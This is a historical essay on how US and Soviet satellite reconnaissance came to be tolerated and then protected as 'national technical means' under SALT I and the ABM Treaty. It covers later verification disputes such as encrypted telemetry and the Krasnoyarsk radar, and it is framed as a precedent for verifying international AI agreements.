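# Satellite reconnaissance and SALT's "national technical means" as a precedent for verifying AI agreements

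## How spy satellites came to be tolerated, 1955–1968

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles and missile defences, and each promised not to interfere with the "national technical means" by which the other checked its compliance. The phrase covers a state's own systems for observing another country from outside its borders, mainly satellites, radars and signals receivers. The promise interests people who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence, because there too a rival may accept a limit but refuse to let foreign inspectors in to check it.

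Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what a state does, such as how many missile silos it has dug. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping its agreement. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter the country, is the most direct way to monitor and also the most intrusive. Robert Perry, a Rand Corporation analyst, recalled in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that American negotiators insisted on some form of it from 1946 until 1970. Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

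That refusal mattered because Washington knew so little about the Soviet Union. After the Second World War, American analysts worked from captured German air photographs and, for some regions, tsarist-era maps (Muszyński-Sulima, *Cold War in Space*, 2023). The KGB caught most of the agents the United States sent in, and Washington suspended the effort in 1954. A 1946 report on Soviet forces called any such report "at best an educated guesswork". Analysts later overestimated Soviet strength, believing that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range bombers, and some senior officers argued for striking first.

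### From Open Skies to CORONA

President Eisenhower first sought Soviet consent to aerial photography, proposing a plan called Open Skies at the Geneva summit of July 1955. Each country would give the other blueprints of its military installations and let the other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the plan as an "espionage plot". Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, attribute the refusal to both a defence of sovereign airspace and a wish to hide Soviet weakness. Muszyński-Sulima adds that the Soviets had less to gain, since the KGB had little trouble infiltrating the American government.

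Eisenhower then went ahead without Soviet consent. The Air Force released 516 camera balloons to drift over Soviet territory and recovered 54, of which 34 carried useful photographs. The CIA flew the U-2, which was built to cruise above Soviet defences. These flights plainly broke the rule that a state controls the air above its land, which 52 states had written into the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The Soviets took the rule very seriously, although they did not join the convention until 1970.

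Nobody had settled whether the rule applied in orbit. On 4 October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which crossed the United States and other countries without their permission. The launch frightened the American public, but inside the government, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles observed four days later that it had established "the international characteristic of orbital space". By 1959 a United Nations committee thought that such flights might have started a general rule that space was free for everyone to explore and use (its report is reprinted in Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space*). However, the committee considered only peaceful uses, and it left open whether photographing another country's missile bases was one of them.

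Soviet radar crews had tracked the U-2 from its first flights, and on 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot one down. The Soviets captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, along with his camera and film. At a summit in Paris that month, Khrushchev demanded an apology. President de Gaulle replied that Soviet satellites probably passed over France every day and that he was not making a fuss about it. Khrushchev answered that he cared only about what flew over the Soviet Union "with a man in it", and Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

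In February 1958 Eisenhower had approved CORONA, a CIA-led photographic satellite that flew under the cover of a scientific programme called DISCOVERER. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, lasted one day and yielded more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007). On 20 August the New York Times reported the recovery of a space capsule on the same front page as the Soviet prison sentence of the U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers, but did not reveal that the capsule held photographs of the Soviet Union.

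CORONA satellites returned their pictures on film. A capsule carried the exposed film down from orbit, and an Air Force cargo plane caught the capsule in mid-air. Processing the film and delivering it to the photo-interpreters in Washington could take several more days. Early satellites stayed up for about a day before their film came down; by 1966 each CORONA carried two capsules, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts.

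CORONA's photographs covered vast areas and showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, but few of their technical details. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, photographed a small number of places about as sharply as the U-2 did. Interpreters searched CORONA film for a new missile base, then used a GAMBIT photograph of it to estimate the missile's range. They also used intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Photographs still could not show what was under a roof. Khrushchev told the American ambassador in July 1962 that the Soviet satellite photographs he had seen showed factories but not what the factories made, and that it was "always possible to conceal essential information".

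### The argument at the United Nations

Khrushchev was relaxed about spy satellites in private, but his diplomats still sought a ban. In September 1962 the Soviet Union proposed an agreement on rescuing astronauts and returning stray spacecraft to their owners. The draft exempted any craft found to carry devices for collecting intelligence over another state, so Moscow could have kept any CORONA capsule it recovered. That December the Hungarian delegate cited press reports of up to twenty American reconnaissance launches. The delegate argued in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962) that if the United States claimed a right to spy on other countries, it must accept that they had the same right.

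The Soviet Union made its fullest case against satellite reconnaissance on 16 April 1963, when its chief delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, announced a draft declaration of eleven principles. The New Zealand newspaper The Press covered the announcement in *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963). Under the second principle, all states were free to explore and use space, but under the ninth, gathering intelligence by satellite over a foreign state was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". Moscow thus accepted that satellites could pass over other countries, as its own did, but objected to using them for spying.

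American officials replied that international law did not prohibit observation. They compared space to the high seas, from which any ship may lawfully watch a foreign coast. *Surveillance from Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes both this argument and the Soviet rejection of it. The American draft declaration of December 1962 said that space was free for use by all and did not mention observation.

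The US government defended its right to observe other countries from space but stopped acknowledging that it was doing so. It had earlier been fairly open about SAMOS, an Air Force reconnaissance satellite. Officials publicly announced one successful SAMOS launch and two failures, according to a history released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency set up in 1961 to manage the satellites. On 23 March 1962 the Defense Department classified the details of every military space programme, including harmless ones. Richelson quotes the reasoning of the time as "at night all cats are grey", meaning that classifying only the sensitive launches would have revealed which ones they were.

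President Kennedy worried that talks on space law and disarmament might restrict the satellite reconnaissance programme. On 26 May 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156*, he raised the question of what counted as legitimate use of space and ordered a review of the American negotiating position. The NSAM 156 committee, which carried out the review, delivered 17 unanimous recommendations on 1 July. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* appears to be the committee's draft. It recommended that officials avoid the word "reconnaissance" and speak of "observation of the earth". It also recommended disclosing nothing in public about the programme's extent or effectiveness, on the grounds that an open challenge would oblige the Soviets, for reasons of prestige, to react strongly. Allies would be told privately and orally, with no documents left behind. According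 to the NRO, all the NATO heads of government had been officially briefed by the end of that summer.

The drafters recognized that secrecy was hurting American diplomacy. Negotiators could not explain why they resisted apparently minor clauses, and risked isolation even among friends. The drafters also expected that the Soviets might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963, and doubted that the United States could prevent them from trying. They therefore wanted American diplomats to spread the idea that interference with any space vehicle in peacetime was "inadmissible and illegal". The same idea is at the core of the rule that the American and Soviet governments signed ten years later.

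The Soviet demand for a ban on satellite reconnaissance disappeared from the UN texts in the last months of 1963. Sislin and Caddell report that in September the Soviet ambassador was still amending a draft to "fix the prohibition" on collecting intelligence by satellite. On 13 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted its Declaration of Legal Principles for outer space, which contains no such prohibition. The date comes from an editors' note to *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, a State Department memorandum by Cleveland and Meeker from that summer. They had urged a new approach to Moscow, arguing that the test ban talks and the Soviet quarrel with China had improved the prospects, and parts of the paper they proposed to give the Soviets were included in the declaration. The Soviets voted for the declaration without saying that the Americans were right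 about satellite reconnaissance.

### Why Moscow stopped objecting

The most obvious explanation is that the Soviets had begun photographing from orbit themselves. Zenit, their film-return satellite, first succeeded in 1962, and a ban would have outlawed it along with CORONA. The Americans knew about the Soviet photography by July 1963, when the CIA's director told the secretary of state that the agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite images, according to a memorandum described in *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015). But Soviet diplomats kept asking for a ban for more than a year after Zenit flew, so having the satellite does not by itself explain the timing.

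The political scientist Gerald Steinberg attributes the outcome to informal bargaining, in which rivals arrive at a rule through signals and restraint without signing anything. American silence fits that account well, and so do Khrushchev's private remarks, some of which the State Department collected in a secret memorandum in 1964. In May 1964, while complaining to the journalist Drew Pearson about American aircraft over Cuba, Khrushchev said that the United States could get what it wanted "by satellites without overflights", and offered to exchange photographs with President Johnson. The bargain may still have been unfinished six months after the UN vote, however. On 1 June 1964 Thomas Hughes, who ran the department's intelligence bureau, wrote that Moscow had still not publicly conceded that satellite reconnaissance was legitimate and might be keeping the concession as a "bargaining counter".

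It is also unclear what the Americans gave in return. One possibility is the General Assembly resolution of 17 October 1963 against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which welcomed statements by both powers that they did not intend to do so. The resolution was adopted within the same few months, but any link is a guess.

The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote of a "reconnaissance satellite regime" and traced it to a shared interest in predictability, because a government that can count its rival's missiles need not plan for the worst. Muszyński-Sulima similarly argues that satellite intelligence calmed American policy, but cautions that Gaddis wrote before the declassifications of 1995 and that most of the Russian archives remain closed. Predictability seems a better explanation of why the tolerance lasted than of why it began. In the 1950s the fear of the unknown was largely American,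 and Soviet leaders had some reason to keep the Americans guessing. Zenit probably mattered more in 1963, because Moscow then had its own spy satellites to protect, and Washington's silence made it easier to drop the demand. The Soviet side of any such account is inferred, mostly from American files.

### From tolerance to verification

Tolerating spy satellites was a smaller step than trusting them to verify a treaty. The first treaty to depend on satellites was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States monitored compliance partly with its Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere or in space. Khrushchev had gone further in July 1963, Perry notes, when he suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace on-site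 inspection in verifying a test ban.

Perry also wrote that the phrase "national technical means" entered the language of arms control in this treaty, succeeding the "existing means of detection" of the 1961 talks, and that the Soviets contributed the word "technical". But the treaty's five articles, which Christol reprints in full, contain neither the phrase nor any provision for verification. Perry may have been thinking of the negotiations. The phrase became treaty law only in 1972, in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and the matching article of the Interim Agreement.

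Meanwhile, American officials were working out what the satellites could verify. A paper of January 1964, filed with the CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), examined how far satellite photography could help check the disarmament proposals then under discussion. In June Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed an international body to store, and perhaps interpret, photographs from both countries. The CIA had misgivings. Officials who met to discuss the plan recommended publishing a Rand study of verification by satellite, based on unclassified sources, and shelved a proposal to talk to Khrushchev about the programme's success. In March 1967 President Johnson said that thanks to space photography "we know how many missiles the enemy has" (quoted by Muszyński-Sulima). The NSAM 156 committee returned to arms limitation and disclosure in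 1968, according to a timeline in the NRO's *NSAM 156 Committee*. The government did not officially acknowledge the programme until 1978, under Jimmy Carter.

As confidence in the photographs grew, the United States slowly relaxed its demand for inspectors. By 1965, Perry writes, some American arms controllers were arguing that satellites and other outside means could adequately verify limits on missile launchers. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could rely on "our own unilateral capability". After July 1968 the government was privately willing to accept an agreement without close inspection.

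By 1968, analysts were confident enough to write in an intelligence report, "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.) A CIA history quoted in The Space Review attributes the sentence to the analysts' belief that CORONA would have photographed any such missile. Because the claim rested on finding nothing, it could hold only if the cameras had covered all the ground where a complex might stand, and if a complex was too large to hide.

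## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty protected satellites from interference, 1969–1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The United States intended to verify any agreement with satellites that it still would not publicly acknowledge. Officials called this secret the "fact of", short for "the fact of satellite reconnaissance", and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) did not want anyone to disclose it. Yet Congress was unlikely to accept a treaty without inspectors unless someone explained how the United States would detect violations, which meant discussing the secret satellites.

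The State Department's draft for the NSAM 156 committee's review, which ran until May 1969, called for declassifying the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance and talking frankly with the Soviets. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) agreed. But according to an NRO record, the final position allowed officials to use only the term "national means of verification".

As an alternative, NASA administrator Thomas Paine sent a top-secret proposal in May 1969 for a new satellite that would operate openly and only verify the treaty. The reasoning, which The Space Review found in declassified files, was that neither country would have to reveal anything about its secret satellites, and that if one of those spotted a violation, the open satellite would give Washington a basis for raising it. NRO staff thought such a satellite would be credible for verification, but they saw political dangers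 in offering it and considered the discussion premature. The administration did not take up the idea, so the secret satellites had to verify the treaty as well as gather intelligence.

The talks saved one secret satellite, HEXAGON, which was meant to combine the sharpness of GAMBIT with the wide coverage of CORONA. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, objected. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan for SALT, quickly wrote a series of papers showing that the American proposals all depended on the large-scale search photography that HEXAGON would supply. Nixon reinstated HEXAGON and cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory instead. The Budget Bureau tried to cancel HEXAGON again that November, just as the talks began, but failed. The first HEXAGON flew in June 1971.

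Officials at the NRO, which ran the satellites, had less faith in them than the negotiators did. In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that its representative in the verification group needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". A month later another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what it could verify. The NRO then asked for a formal consulting role, partly to explain the limits of its systems before the negotiators relied on them.

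The NRO also worried about its workload. In October 1969 it was planning four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT launches a year, and it calculated that the most demanding treaty would require six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The additional HEXAGONs would have searched built-up areas for mobile land-based missile defences. The actual treaty was easier to monitor. The NRO launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, then two a year, and still considered that enough.

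### What the verification articles required

By the end of 1970 the two delegations had an informal understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means or deliberately hide things from them. An NRO debriefing attributed the Soviet position to a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The Americans had reason to want the promise in writing, because the Soviets had tested an anti-satellite weapon in October. French newspapers then reported interference with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of it, but the reports worried NATO allies, who feared that SALT might not produce a specific clause on non-interference. The NRO complained that allies were discussing American satellites in an international forum.

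Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972) sets out the verification rules in three paragraphs, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them.

Under the first paragraph, each side verifies compliance with the national technical means "at its disposal", in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". The treaty neither lists these means nor specifies which principles apply. Major Harold Coyle, the NRO officer who followed the talks, noted in *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972) that the delegations had never specifically discussed either point. These omissions mattered because the second paragraph protects only means operating in accordance with the first. A government that considered some form of spying unlawful could obstruct it and still claim to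 be complying with the treaty.

The Americans planned to close this gap by stating for the record that the first paragraph "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". Working-level Soviet officials at first agreed to stay silent when the Americans read out the statement. On 2 February 1972 they changed their minds and planned to answer any such statement by saying that Article XII was adequate as it stood and that, if American practices were legal, no clarification was necessary.

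Coyle's memorandum of 16 March records how the agencies divided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, or at least a unilateral one that the Soviets did not answer. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement in any case. ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement at all. Coyle reported speculation that without a statement the Soviets might later challenge the satellites, or the American listening stations in third countries. But a statement might also provoke a Soviet reply that put on record a disagreement about the practices the Americans wanted to protect.

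The side that wanted no statement on the legality of current practices seems to have prevailed. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), which the two governments published with the treaty, includes none. The disputed wording appeared instead in the letter of 10 June 1972 that submitted the agreements to Nixon, in which the Department of State (1972) explained that the first paragraph required no changes from "current operating practices and procedures". The Americans gave this interpretation to Nixon and Congress but could not get the Soviets to accept it in the record.

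The second paragraph contains the promise not to interfere. The State Department's letter gave the example of interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification of the Treaty", which came close to admitting that the United States had such a satellite. The treaty does not define interference. Destroying a satellite plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether aiming a radar beam at one or testing a weapon that could destroy one also does. The article does not prohibit building such weapons. Since neither government would identify its satellites, neither could say exactly which ones the promise covered.

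In the third paragraph, each side promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The next sentence exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could therefore continue, but a new roof over a missile silo would invite a complaint. The treaty does not describe either country's practices in 1972, so a dispute over a new roof would also involve a dispute over what those practices had been. The treaty also does not mention telemetry, although American planners in 1969 had wanted a rule against suppressing it.

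Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Either side could use it to raise ambiguous activities and volunteer information about its own activities. The commission could also consider "unintended interference", so the drafters evidently expected some interference to be accidental. It had no inspectors and could not rule on who was right.

### Limits on things that satellites could count

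The negotiators mostly limited large, stationary objects, and missile silos were ideal. A CIA memorandum, *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970), reports that American satellites found 215 new Soviet ICBM silos in the year to March 1970, and that analysts could tell which type of missile each was for. The Interim Agreement accordingly limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, but did not limit how many missiles a country could make or store. It banned new ICBM silos for five years and allowed existing silos to be enlarged by no more than 10–15 percent during modernization.

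| Item | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers, frozen at the 1972 level | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Areas with missile defences | 2 | 2 |
| ABM launchers in each area | 100 | 100 |
| ABM interceptors at launch sites in each area | 100 | 100 |

The Soviet ICBM figure is an American estimate that the State Department gave to Congress. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. The treaty also restricted the large radars that a missile defence needs, which are difficult to hide. However, either side could build a large radar anywhere for tracking objects in space or for use as national technical means. This exception was harder to check, because a photograph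 shows a radar's size much better than its purpose.

The Interim Agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs. The NRO had worried about having to monitor large areas for them, and the United States settled for announcing that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The most important omission was MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. A photograph of a silo cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so American planners looked for a way to limit testing instead. They considered a ban on releasing several objects in space, as a MIRV does, but reconnaissance satellites did this too. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two film capsules, and HEXAGON would carry four and return about one a week. The panel working on MIRVs could not write a ban that stopped the missile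 tests and spared the satellites. One of the officials who received its report was displeased and proposed to write the definition himself, according to *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969).

Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO explained why it was so difficult to distinguish MIRV tests from film capsule returns in *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (1969), which The Space Review quotes. A film capsule meets a lot of drag and slows down high in the atmosphere, while a warhead usually keeps most of its speed until much lower, so an observer with good radar might tell them apart. But a country could test a MIRV with reentry vehicles of almost any drag and weight, including those of a film capsule, and both kinds of vehicle could have their own small rockets. Allen also considered the time and place of release, and found nothing distinctive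 enough for a verifiable ban. A proposed ban on manoeuvring in space would also have applied to the CORONA and GAMBIT reconnaissance satellites, which fired engines to adjust their orbits.

John Meceda, an NRO captain, also pointed out that if the United States challenged a Soviet satellite over a change in its number of capsules, the Soviets could challenge the first HEXAGON on the same grounds.

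The treaty did cover air-defence missiles. Some American defence technologists feared that the Soviets could upgrade the SA-5, which was built to shoot down aircraft, into a missile defence much larger than the treaty allowed, but intelligence analysts doubted it. In June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually all of the system's components, as the CIA had been saying for years. Article VI nevertheless prohibited both giving missiles other than ABM interceptors the ability to intercept ballistic missiles and testing them "in an ABM mode".

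Satellites could not observe a missile's abilities directly, but they might detect a test of them. On 7 April 1972 the American delegation listed events that it would treat as such a test, including firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or to an altitude no aircraft could reach. This was only the American reading of the treaty, and it committed American intelligence to detecting the listed events. Allen, by then a general, wrote in August that a missile defence disguised as air defence "poses difficult problems". The Soviets would be hiding the programme, and they could leave out the telemetry without giving grounds for protest because operational air-defence missiles often flew without it.

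### When a deal can do without inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for agreements like these. Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race, such as how to attack a base they checked for banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side is too dangerous for the other. Two rivals can avoid the problem if each can see enough from outside to detect cheating.

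Their model specifies how much is enough. State A watches state B, which has agreed not to arm but may do so secretly. In each period B decides whether to cheat. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one, and is a little less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
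- τ is the chance that A's own intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- k is what one period of arming costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
- V is what B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new arms minus the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the reward B stands to lose. A can offer B at most S for complying, and withdraws the reward if it learns of the cheating, either because B succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons or because A's intelligence services detect the attempt first.

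Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.2 and W − V = 10. The right side is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least about 0.33. A τ this low is enough because A gets a new chance to notice in every period, and a B that kept cheating would have only about one chance in four of succeeding before A caught it. The threshold depends heavily on the weapon. If secret arming were twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ = 0.2), τ would have to be at least about 0.87. If the new arms were instead worth half as much (W − V = 5), it would have to be only about 0.05.

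Silos suit such a deal well because they take a long time to build, satellites see them easily, and a few extra make little difference when each side has over a thousand. A disguised nationwide missile defence would be worth far more to the cheater and much harder to see. The NRO's complaints also bear on τ, because a government decides whether to sign based on its own estimate of τ, and in 1971 the officials who operated the satellites thought the negotiators' estimate was too high. The model also leaves out false alarms, on the grounds that a modest number would not change the result much, but the long argument over the SA-5 was about a possible false alarm.

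Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off throughout the Cold War. The CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspection would reduce Soviet concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviets acknowledged the same difficulty in a 1959 disarmament proposal at the UN. The closest comparison with SALT I is a proposed freeze on strategic weapons, which failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success to better satellites. That is plausible, but CORONA had been flying for four years by 1964, so the improvement must have been in coverage and analysts' confidence. The Soviets also had another reason to refuse the freeze, because it would have left them behind in missiles, whereas by 1972 they had more ICBM launchers than the Americans.

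Other scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. This is a reasonable answer for agreements that fail, but SALT I succeeded, and politics may explain much of its timing. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter about the Defense Department's delegate Paul Nitze, portrays Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger as eager for a deal before the 1972 presidential campaign and indifferent to its details. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the administration also sought an advantage over the Soviets.

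The trade-off is more useful for explaining what the agreements limited, though it is not the only possible explanation in the case of MIRVs. Allen could not define a verifiable test ban, but the United States was also putting MIRVs on its missiles, which gave it a lead in warheads, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes. In 1969 Meceda gave another reason for caution, arguing that Congress would never pay for secret tests, so a ban would stop the Americans but might not stop the Soviets.

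## How the non-interference rule has fared since 1972

The Standing Consultative Commission first met in Geneva in 1973, and American and Soviet delegates then usually held two private sessions a year. An early case concerned about 150 silos of a new design that American intelligence found in 1973 at missile fields along the Trans-Siberian railway. The Interim Agreement banned new ICBM silos. These had a missile silo's shape, blow-away doors and suspension gear, but the Soviets said they were launch control centres. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study critical of Moscow that draws on a State Department report to the Senate, records that Washington closed the matter in early 1977. By then it had concluded that the Soviets were using the silos as control centres.

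In another case, the Soviets disclosed a delay before the Americans could object. They had to dismantle old launchers as new missile submarines entered service, and by 1976 they had 51 to dismantle. Soviet delegates told the commission that 41 would be late. They accepted an American demand to start no more submarine sea trials until they had caught up, and the State Department reported that they kept their word.

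Washington had less success with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres and replaced a missile of 69. In 1972 the United States had announced that it would treat any missile much larger than the existing light ones as "heavy", a class the agreement restricted. The Soviets had never accepted that definition, and they had not enlarged their silos by more than the agreed 10–15 percent. The State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. American intelligence had measured the missile well enough, but the negotiators had failed to get a limit on its size.

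### What counted as adequate verification

American officials asked whether verification was "adequate", meaning that they would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond, even if they missed smaller infractions. Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, defined adequacy as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. They also argued that the United States could act on strong suspicion without courtroom proof, and that an evasive Soviet answer in the commission would itself be evidence.

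Milburn and Watman supported their case with a short calculation. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could observe all but the first. Even if it had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each of the other four stages, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. This assumes the four chances are independent, but a long gap in satellite coverage could hide several stages at once. Perry's *Breakout Warning* (1977), a secret Rand study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned of such a gap because the United States had few spare satellites. Perry also found that Soviet concealment had increased after 1968 and again after 1972.

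President Carter needed to convince the Senate that satellites could verify the next agreement, SALT II, and their secrecy again made this difficult. On 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center, he called photoreconnaissance satellites "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs" and credited them with monitoring arms control agreements. Carter released no photographs with this admission, and the satellites that intercepted signals stayed secret. Officials had feared since 1962 that openness would force Moscow to react strongly, but the Soviets did not revive their campaign against satellite reconnaissance.

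### Encrypted telemetry

Telemetry became more important as the talks moved from counting launchers to limiting what missiles could do. Data on fuel flow, for example, helped analysts estimate a missile's range and throw-weight (the load it could carry). In the mid-1970s the Soviets encrypted telemetry from tests of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile built from two stages of an ICBM. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel instead of ballast, it might have reached intercontinental range.

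Critics called the encryption deliberate concealment. But the Interim Agreement prohibited only concealment that impeded its own verification, and counting launchers required little telemetry.

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, made telemetry relevant because it allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM and defined a new type partly by changes of more than 5 percent in launch weight or throw-weight. A common understanding attached to Article XV let both sides encrypt telemetry except where withholding it would impede verification of the treaty. To invoke this exception, the Americans would have to tell the Soviets which data they needed, which would reveal what they could intercept and read. Soviet delegates later asked for this information, and the Americans declined to give it. The United States had also lost its listening stations in Iran to the revolution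 shortly before the signing.

SALT II never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect its terms. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviets had violated those terms by encrypting signals from missile tests. It also charged that the SS-25, a mobile ICBM, was a second new type of missile, which the treaty banned. Moscow called the SS-25 a permitted update of an older missile, the SS-13. The dispute was about throw-weight, which encryption made harder to establish. Anyone who intercepted the signals could tell that they were encrypted, but it was much harder to show that the missing data mattered, and the Standing Consultative Commission never settled that question.

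### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a very large radar that the Soviets had started building some years earlier north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could also help direct interceptors. Because radars this large take years to build, the drafters wanted to stop either side from using them to prepare a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

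The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The Americans answered that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for watching satellites. They could see its location and orientation in the photographs but had to infer its purpose. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the "almost certainly".

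Moscow denied the charge for six years. In September 1987 it let three American congressmen visit the site, where they found an unfinished building. The Soviets then stopped construction and offered to give up the radar if the United States gave up its modernized radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow considered illegal. Washington refused and warned in 1988 that it might declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to suspend or end the treaty. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet legislature that the radar had been an open violation. Former Soviet officials have since explained that a lawful site on the Arctic coast would have cost much more.

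Verification met the standard of adequacy because the Americans found the radar years before it could have operated. Getting the Soviets to correct the violation took longer because the commission could not order anything, and neither American protests nor the offered trade persuaded them until Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations.

### Weapons against satellites

Both sides prepared to destroy each other's satellites despite the non-interference promise. The Soviet anti-satellite weapon entered an orbit close to its target's, approached the target within one or two revolutions and exploded into fragments. The Soviets stopped testing it at the end of 1971, shortly before they signed the ABM Treaty, and resumed in February 1976. In January 1977, two days before leaving office, President Ford ordered the development of an American anti-satellite weapon.

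The Soviets did not breach the rule by building and testing anti-satellite weapons, because they fired only at their own targets. Harris, in *Breakout Part I*, a Rand draft from about 1977, added that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not necessarily other anti-satellite weapons. Harris also thought the rule protected satellites less than Americans assumed. It covered only the verification of particular treaties, so the Soviets had "virtually no legal duty" to leave a satellite alone while it gathered other intelligence. Moscow might even argue that using a very sharp camera was espionage rather than observation.

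Interference could also be hard to recognize. In late 1975 intense infrared radiation affected American early-warning satellites over the Soviet Union, and the press reported a possible Soviet laser attack. The Pentagon concluded the source was burning gas pipelines. Perry worried about the opposite error, that the Americans would mistake the Soviets' disabling of a satellite for an ordinary breakdown.

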